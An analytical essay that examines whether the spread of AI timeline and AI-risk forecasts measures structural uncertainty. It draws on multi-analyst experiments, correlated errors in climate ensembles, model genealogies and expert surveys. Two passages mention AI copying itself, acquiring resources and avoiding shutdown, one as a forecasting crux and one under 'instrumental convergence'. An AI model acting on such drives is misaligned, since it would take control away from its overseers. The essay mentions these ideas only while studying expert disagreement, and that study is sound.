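In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Per Engzell (2023) doubts that the experiment tested a single hypothesis. He points out that the teams had at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, so their results should have differed even if they had agreed on everything else. Much of the variation was between results from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They weren't looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

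This defends the experiment as a picture of ordinary research. But anyone who uses the range of results to measure structural uncertainty has to accept Engzell's point that part of the range comes from teams answering different questions. The 82.4% figure is less vulnerable to this objection than the 95.2% figure because it leaves out variation within each team.

*Nonstandard Errors* (2024), by Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, reports a finance experiment in which 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. It calls the variation between teams a nonstandard error, by analogy with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only a sample. An earlier version, *Non-standard errors* (2021), reports that the two are about the same size. If they were exactly equal, half of the total variance would lie between teams, slightly more than in the example with three timeline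 models. Peer feedback reduced the variation between teams, and participants underestimated its size.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which avoids the risk in such experiments that organisers pick unusually contentious questions. At least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each study, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

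These experiments suggest that disagreement is normal among AI models that share inputs. Skilled people with identical data and little incentive to reach a particular answer still reach different ones, so modellers who all start from METR's measurements can differ by years without any of them being careless or biased. The experiments also support Draper's claim that a single analysis leaves out a source of error. In the finance experiment, this error was about as large as the one analysts normally report. But nobody knows the right answers to the questions the teams studied, so the experiments can't show how often the truth lies inside the range of a group's results. AI modellers also set many of their parameters by judgement instead of estimating them from data, so their prior beliefs have more room to influence the result than the teams' beliefs did in the experiments.

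### What the reading assumes

The spread of AI forecasts measures structural uncertainty only if the models estimate the same quantity, fairly represent the plausible structures, and have defensible weights. Changing the three-model example shows how much each condition matters.

| Change to the example | Variance within | Variance between | Overall standard deviation (years) | Share from structure |
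|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 21.6 | 7.0 | 43% |
| Model C's date for the shared milestone is 2034 | 28 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 13% |
| Nobody has built model C | 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Models A and B get 45% each and C gets 10% | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.1 | 40% |

In the first variation, model C's date of 2040 is for a harder milestone than the one in models A and B. For their milestone, model C would give 2034, and most of the apparent structural uncertainty disappears. Draper's oil models could not have this problem, because all ten forecast the price of a barrel of oil in the same year. AI timeline models have no such common target, so people who think the spread mostly reflects definitions and judgement first check whether the models forecast the same milestone.

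If nobody has built model C, the overall standard deviation is half as large, although the world is no more predictable. To avoid such gaps, Draper recommends adding model structures that are plausible given the data and have substantially different consequences. Draper, Hodges and colleagues had called this "staking out the corners in model space" in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1987). Nobody planned the set of published AI models this way. Each group built a model it found convincing, often with equations borrowed from another group, and this is the main reason some people think the spread is too narrow.

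Even a careful search can't include a structure that nobody has thought of. Draper considered setting aside some probability for "other", but concluded that there was no general way to decide how much to set aside or which outcomes to assign it to. Leaving a structure out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

The weights are easiest to defend when they come from data. In the shuttle analysis, each structure started with a probability of one in six. The flight records reduced the probability of the structure with no temperature effect to 0.5% and raised three of the others to nearly 30% each. METR's measurements separate the competing time-horizon curves much less sharply, so a forecaster's final weights stay close to their initial judgements. Lifland's weights for steady, shortening and lengthening doubling times were judgements of this kind.

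Forecasters can also learn weights from experience. Draper suggests pretending a past date is the present, forecasting the years since, and adjusting the weights until the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. Epoch AI's comparison of capability curves was loosely similar but covered much shorter periods.

When neither method settles the weights, a forecaster can still test how much they matter by varying them. Draper repeated the oil calculation with quite different scenario weights and reached similar conclusions. In the three-model example, cutting model C's weight from a third to 10% hardly changes the share of variance that comes from structure. But it lowers the overall standard deviation from 7 years to 5 and moves the average date from late 2033 to mid-2031.

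## The view that the spread understates structural uncertainty

When models share a mistake, the spread of their forecasts understates the uncertainty, because an error that moves every forecast three years in the same direction leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If AI risk models share many such errors, the spread of their forecasts is at best a lower bound on structural uncertainty.

### How much a shared error hides

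Suppose n models forecast the same date. Each model's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. Each error then splits into a part c that all the models share and a part u that belongs to one model alone:

error of model i = c + uᵢ

The shared part has variance rs². Each individual part has variance (1 − r)s² and is independent of everything else.

Subtracting one forecast from another cancels c, so the differences between forecasts reflect only the individual parts. The expected sample variance of the forecasts is therefore

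s²(1 − r)

Averaging the forecasts shrinks the individual parts but leaves c untouched. The variance of the average's error is

rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = s² · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent models would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent models that would carry the same information:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If six models have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, their spread is about 55% of the true standard deviation, and together they provide about as much information as 1.3 independent models.

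| Correlation r | Share of the true standard deviation that the spread shows | Six models count as | Unlimited models count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 84% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 55% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the true standard deviation is five years and r is 0.7, the six forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. Someone who assumed the models were independent would calculate a standard error of 1.1 years for their average, but the correct figure is 4.3 years.

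A forecaster can't estimate r, the correlation between the models' errors, from the forecasts alone. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of three years, the models may be independent with typical errors of three years, or their errors may have a correlation of 0.9 and a typical size of 9.5 years. Telling these cases apart requires either outcomes to check the models against or knowledge of how the models were built.

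### How climate scientists measure dependence

In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) compared 23 climate models from 16 institutions with observed surface temperatures. They mapped each model's errors and calculated the correlation between every pair of maps. Most correlations were positive, and some reached 0.9 when both models came from the same institution or were versions of one model at different resolutions.

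The error that remained after averaging 22 models was two to three times as large as it would have been if their errors were independent, and adding models beyond the tenth made almost no difference. Knutti and his co-authors estimated that more than half of the typical error would remain even after averaging infinitely many such models. In the formula above, that remaining share is √r, so r must be more than 0.25, and no number of similar models could count as more than four independent ones.

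Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, used 35 quantities, including rainfall and cloud cover, and somewhat different formulas. After removing the error pattern common to all 24 of their models, they found that the effective number of models was 7.5 or 9, depending on the method. With the common error left in, one of the methods gave only three or four. Nine pairs of models remained clearly similar after the removal, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code.

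Other researchers have traced how climate models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. The groups matched known relationships, such as a shared institution, a shared atmospheric component or successive versions of one model. A 2013 sequel with the same main title found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023) traced the code itself and identified 12 main families. Weighting models by family partly reconciled two generations of models that disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

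*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews the weaknesses of both ways of drawing a tree. A tree based on outputs can mislead because models with different mechanisms can produce matching outputs. A tree based on ancestry avoids that problem, but modellers often don't publish their code or its full history. One researcher used version numbers instead and found that sharing even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably closer.

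Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, propose a test of model dependence that needs no outcome data. A researcher sees a set of unlabelled model outputs and judges which one came from MIROC, a Japanese model. The researcher then sees the output of MRI, a model from a neighbouring institute. A researcher who now favours outputs that resemble MRI's regards the two models as dependent, and the size of the change measures how dependent the researcher thinks they are.

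### How the AI models descend from one another

Annan and Hargreaves's test also works for AI forecasts. Someone who learned the date forecast by the AI Futures Model would have good reason to revise a guess about the date from METR's simpler model, because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes that model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Most well-known timeline models belong to one of two families, one starting from the human brain and the other from METR's time horizons.

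| Model | What it took from earlier work | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | The idea of using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs | Used the cost of training a brain instead of running one |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | The brain-based requirement | Added AI that automates research |
| GATE | The brain-based requirement and the automation of research | Added feedback from the wider economy |
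| AI 2027, time-horizon method (April 2025) | METR's time-horizon trend | Added AI that speeds up research |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | METR's trend, and effective compute as in the brain-based models | Added research taste and computing power for experiments |
| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | The AI Futures Model, cut from 33 parameters to 8 | Dropped time horizons and research taste |

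The brain-based family of models is older than Cotra's report. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had already based forecasts on the number of operations the brain performs per second. The two families overlap, since the AI Futures Model forecasts the growth of training computation much as the brain-based models do.

A METR researcher wrote the simpler model in about 15 hours. None of its components was new, and its parameter values were educated guesses, partly taken from other timeline models. The model predicted 99% automation of AI research in 2032, which the researcher took as a sign that the conclusions of the AI Futures Model were "fairly robust to simplifications". After trying other variations, the researcher expected any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately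 slowed it.

These variations show that the early dates don't depend on the details the researcher changed. The simpler model doesn't use time horizons, so a flaw in METR's trend could affect it only through the borrowed parameter values. But all the variations share the core assumption that AI automates a growing share of research, which speeds up its own progress. The researcher wanted to test that assumption on pre-2026 data, but thought this was probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

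Shared data can also move several forecasts at once. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling times because of METR's enlarged set of tasks and newer results. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. METR's report for that winter described the new set of tasks as already nearly saturated, meaning the best AI could do almost all of them, so every forecast that relied on those tasks was about to lose its best evidence at the same time.

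Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of AI timeline models, because the milestones they predict haven't happened yet. As a made-up example, suppose six models form two families of three, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 within each family and 0.5 between families. The six count as 1.40 independent models. Keeping just one model from each family gives 1.33, so the other four add almost nothing.

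### What most of the models leave out

A factor that every model omits contributes to the shared error c. Modellers know about some of these omissions and have views about whether they bias the estimates up or down.

| Left out of most models | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Limits on training data | Later dates |
| Mistakes that nobody has found yet | Later dates and slower takeoff |
| Abilities that today's methods may not produce, such as continual learning | Later dates, if AI research needs them |
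| AI that designs and makes hardware or automates the wider economy | Faster takeoff |
| A shift towards research that needs fewer chips | Faster takeoff |
| Government action | Later dates if governments slow development, earlier if they subsidise it |

The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, especially if AI-generated data proved a poor substitute for human data. He moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of data and undiscovered mistakes. He adjusted for hardware and economic automation in the other direction, towards a faster takeoff, because he thought they might make a substantial difference within a year.

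A few models include some of these factors, such as hardware research in the Full Takeoff Model and the wider economy in GATE. Government action is harder to include because it depends on political decisions that the forecasts may influence. METR's simpler model treats a deliberate slowdown as an exception to its forecast, without assigning it a probability.

Omissions that push in opposite directions may leave the average forecast about right, but they still add uncertainty. Suppose one omitted factor shifts the date being forecast by an amount with a standard deviation of two years, and another, unrelated factor shifts it the other way with the same standard deviation. Together they add a standard deviation of 2.8 years, and none of it appears in the spread between models that leave both out.

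The modellers treated their own model's range as too narrow. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Lifland pushed back the date by which he was 90% sure AGI would exist, from 2062 to 2085.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Undiscovered mistakes matter most when a model gives a very low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem in safety reports on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

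P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a second term of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk it reported, which was below two in a billion a year. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found a flaw in the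 argument, though correcting it left the estimated risk very low.

Ord and his colleagues find the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty too crude. They separate an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory, and the calculations. The AI 2027 timelines had a calculation error, the interpolation bug, and a modelling error, the neglect of diminishing returns. An error in the background theory is worse for anyone who relies on the spread, because models built on the same theory share the error. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Other physicists using different cooling models would have left out the same source of heat.

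When applied to AI, the formula affects low and moderate estimates very differently. Suppose a risk model has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 10% if the model is unsound.

| Estimate from the model | After allowing for an unsound argument |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (the strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories*) | 0.51% |
| 5.1% (Carlsmith's chain) | 5.3% |
| 65.6% (the pessimist in *AI Survival Stories*) | 62.8% |

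The optimist's risk rises about fiftyfold, while Carlsmith's hardly changes. Ord and his colleagues also note that the correction has little effect on moderate risks and lowers very high estimates. The correction is therefore a strong objection to claims that catastrophe is almost impossible or almost certain, but a weak one to estimates in between. Its main difficulty is estimating the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the optimist's case, nearly all of the 0.51% comes from multiplying that probability by the 5% chance that the argument fails, and both numbers are guesses.

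A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the same false assumption would make both fail, the chance is still one in a thousand. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used a series of arguments, each included in case the previous one failed. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any dangerous ones that could lose their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. AI forecasters rarely have arguments as independent as these.

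### Agreement among 241 language models

An experiment from November 2026 shows how closely estimates can agree without being independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

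The language models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was five times as large. If the 241 model answers were independent estimates with no common error, their average of 10.2% would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers would be only as informative as two independent ones.

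Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Developers train language models on overlapping text, which probably includes published surveys of experts. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers also varied less among newer systems, with the standard deviation falling from 5.5 percentage points for those released before March 5, 2026, to 3.4 for those released later. Shared training data or similar alignment methods could produce this narrowing without anyone having learned more about the risk.

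Some of the variation could still be informative. More expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers it possible that newer systems understand their own abilities better, but says the results don't show this. The small spread isn't evidence for either explanation.

Human modellers don't copy one another to this extent, and they can explain their equations. But the same caution applies when one modeller gets similar dates from several methods. Kokotajlo did so with three anchors in August 2026, shortly before new measurements exceeded the predictions of even the most aggressive version of the model.

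### Shared assumptions that may be right

Models may also agree because they are right. Abramowitz and his colleagues point out that climate models should resemble one another wherever the evidence is strong. Adding a model that ignored the standard equations of fluid flow would not improve a set of climate models. Annan and Hargreaves warn that giving less weight to models with similar outputs may penalise accurate models and favour a much worse one because it is different.

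The correlation formula already allows for this, because r measures shared errors, not shared equations. If two models use the same correct equation, that equation adds nothing to c. A family tree therefore shows where shared errors could come from, but not how large they are.

Annan and Hargreaves are also sceptical of effective numbers. One analysis concluded that a set of climate models contained eight effectively independent ones. If their errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the chance that all eight fell on the same side would be one in 128. The range of the models' results would then be a 99% interval for the true value, which Annan and Hargreaves find unrealistic given the limitations all climate models share. For AI forecasts too, an effective number that leaves out the common error can restore the overconfidence it was supposed to remove.

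For AI, this defence works better for some assumptions than for others. Growth in computing power and better algorithms have driven AI progress for years, so every model can reasonably include them. METR's trend also comes from direct measurements, although its tasks are cleaner than real work. There is much less evidence about what time horizon or level of effective compute is enough for an Automated Coder, or about how quickly research taste improves. Nobody has yet observed AI research running without people, so these assumptions have not been tested the way fluid dynamics has. They are also the shared assumptions that most affect forecast dates beyond the next few years.

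The spread among models is a lower bound on structural uncertainty only when every model forecasts the same milestone. If the models' errors have a true standard deviation of five years and a correlation of 0.7, they produce a spread of 2.7 years. If differences in the milestone add an independent standard deviation of five years, the spread rises to 5.7 years, which is larger than the true uncertainty of five years.

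## The view that the spread mostly reflects definitions, priors and judgement

Some of the spread among AI forecasts would remain even if everyone agreed on how AI progress works, because forecasters predict different events, start from different beliefs and use their own judgement to adjust their models' outputs. If these differences account for most of the spread, improving the models' equations would narrow it very little.

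### One event in several wordings

A survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues shows how much wording can matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned respondents to different versions of many questions. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

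Researchers repeatedly forecast that the full automation of labour will come much later than machines that can do every task. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away and the task milestone about 45 years away. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

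Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be feasible, as the question asked. The gap is three times the range of dates from the five well-known timeline models.

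The answer format also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% sure of a milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The forecast for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Respondents were randomly assigned a format and forecast the same event under the same definition, so different theories of AI progress can't explain the twofold difference.

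The survey's questions about catastrophe show a smaller effect, but one that breaks a rule of probability.

| What causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

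Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. With groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain the higher estimate for loss of control. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Published models are less exposed to these effects, because an equation gives the same date however one phrases the question. But modellers choose many of their inputs by judgement, and they can be unclear about what the output refers to. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether it was forecasting when a milestone would actually arrive or when it would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation implied the first while some of them assumed the second. They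 have since chosen the second.

Comparisons between forecasters add further mismatches. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. However, the question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the dates assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the experts' date for an even chance would be around 2057, because a 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% under the assumption, halfway between their conditional median of 2050 and their conditional 75% date of 2065.

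The institute misreported the answers to a similar question on the same panel. It reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say that rapid progress had occurred. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Charts that combine many people's timelines have the same problem. FutureSearch put several forecasters on one chart by defining AGI as the point when most purely cognitive labour is automatable, and conceded that this definition was a stretch for some of them.

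### Three forecasters and one model

Forecasters still disagree even when they agree on the milestone and the model. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all used the AI Futures Model to forecast the Automated Coder milestone.

| Forecaster | 10% sure by | 50% sure by | 90% sure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
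| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' early dates are five months apart, their medians are 26 months apart and their late dates are 40 years apart. Each forecaster chose his own parameters, ran the model and then adjusted the result to get an all-things-considered forecast.

Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier and became slightly more confident in it, so his forecast follows almost entirely from his parameters. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His late date is about 20 years after Kokotajlo's, and roughly 15 of those years come from his adjustment.

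Lifland again added time for undiscovered mistakes and limits on training data. If he added about a year and a half, as he did in December 2025, his parameters alone would give a median of mid-2028, and the adjustment would account for about 18 of the 26 months between his median and Kokotajlo's. The adjustment may have been smaller this time because the milestone was closer.

Much of this judgement is about structure, so the evidence that judgement matters more than structure is weaker than it looks. Each forecaster decided how much weight to give time horizons, coding uplift and revenue as anchors for the model. Lifland's allowance for data concerns a relation that the equations leave out. Halstead worried that progress might come to depend on how well companies can align their AI, which would slow the trend in uplift. If someone built these concerns into new models, the same disagreement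 would appear as a spread between models.

### Whether a model only records its author's beliefs

Critics of *AI 2027* argued that its timelines model merely formalised what its makers already believed. One reader of titotal's critique argued that people who already rejected the case for an early intelligence explosion would still reject it after seeing the model. Many curves fit the past data, so choosing between them depends on assumptions that the model can't support.

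The order of events partly supports the charge. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024, before METR had published its time-horizon trend. The team made the timelines and takeoff forecasts later. These forecasts changed little in the story, because moving its events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland describes the forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

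He also says that past data have little influence on his belief that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. He now puts the probability of such growth at about 90%, up from 45% in the original model. This assumption, which can move the date by years, therefore rests largely on a prior.

But Lifland did not simply write down a date he already held. A year before *AI 2027* came out, his median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s. After METR's trend appeared and he had worked on the simple timelines model, it was about 2031. The new data may have contributed more to this change than the equations did. He also estimated the difficulty of longer tasks before checking how his estimates affected the curve, which made it harder for him to steer the result.

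The usual defence of writing a model down is that other people can then correct it. Lifland says the team wanted a concrete scenario so that readers could point to the parts they found unlikely. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticises even the best forecasters for often publishing probabilities on important questions without the model of the world that produced them. Nobody could have found the interpolation bug or the missing diminishing returns from a median date alone.

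That is a good reason to publish models, but their outputs still depend on their authors' priors. If ten people with different priors each write an honest model, the spread of the models will at first look much like the spread of the priors. Criticism can narrow the models' spread only where someone finds an error or new data bear on an assumption.

### Four months of argument, then eight weeks more

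If people disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 by having 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

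Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can check the forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions, so their near-term records give no reason to trust one side over the other.

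Beliefs about timing explain some of the gap. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That estimate would still be only about half the experts' figure, and the experts had not made the same assumption.

The stalemate may have arisen because participants had spent too little time on AI, so the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The institute asked 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it to work out together why they disagreed, and they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy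 left. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same risk, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
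| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, partly for reasons other than argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

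The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

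This small figure is easy to misread, because a very informative question can leave the expected gap unchanged. To illustrate, the numbers from two examples of informative questions given by Rosenberg and colleagues can be applied to a single event with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person's estimate goes from 25% to 6.2% if the event happens and to 29.7% if it doesn't. A sceptic's goes from 1% to 3.4% if it happens and to 0.4% if it doesn't. The gap between them starts at 24 points, then shrinks to 2.8 if the event happens or grows to 29.3 if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 24 points.

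The reason is that nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If two people agree on how likely an event is, and the same person stays more worried whether or not it happens, finding out won't change the gap between them on average. A question can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about the likely answer or if the answer might reverse which of them is more worried. The 5% therefore shows that the groups expected much the same from the next few years, not that evidence from those years wouldn't change their minds.

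The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the difference between 0.12% and 20% overstates how far apart forecasters usually are. The lack of convergence is not unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers from adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

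### Where opposing arguments part

Two other studies looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool its users could control. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

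The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Field takes this as a reason to explain such concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would change anyone's mind. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

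*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. The system then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, listed the claims that contradicted each other and identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation.

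For existential risk, the comparison covered about 7,500 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. The table shows how common each kind of root disagreement was, and how common it would have been if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often.

| What the speakers disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
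| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. In one typical pair, AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one.

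These results count against the idea that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they use words differently. The method can detect other kinds of dispute, since differences in values made up about a third of the contradictions it found in the debate over AI companions. Still, podcast guests speak to a general audience and rarely state a precise milestone or probability, so a difference in definitions that would matter greatly in a forecast might never come up.

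Disputes about what causes what are also structural in the modeller's sense. Someone who believes that people can always turn AI off has in effect removed several steps from Carlsmith's chain.

### Priors as structure nobody has written down

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same priors and have common knowledge of one another's final probabilities and rationality. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew one another's estimates and still disagreed, so they must have had different priors, reasoned imperfectly or doubted one another's reasoning.

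A prior can be a belief about structure. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Each starting point is a rough model of what happens when something more capable than humans appears, though neither group wrote theirs as equations.

Suppose the risk by 2100 is 0.01% if the slow-change model is right and 25% if the displacement model is right. A forecaster who gives the displacement model a weight of w puts the overall risk at

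25% · w + 0.01% · (1 − w)

The concerned group's 20% corresponds to a weight of 80%, and the sceptics' 0.12% to a weight of less than half a percent. In this example, the two groups agree on every number inside both models, so the whole gap between them is structural.

A weight that low would be hard to justify for a model that nobody has been able to test. More probably, the sceptics also see less danger within the displacement model. If they gave it a weight of 10%, their overall estimate would imply a risk of about 1.1% in that model instead of 25%. They doubted that even advanced AI could easily kill everyone, which is a disagreement about a parameter.

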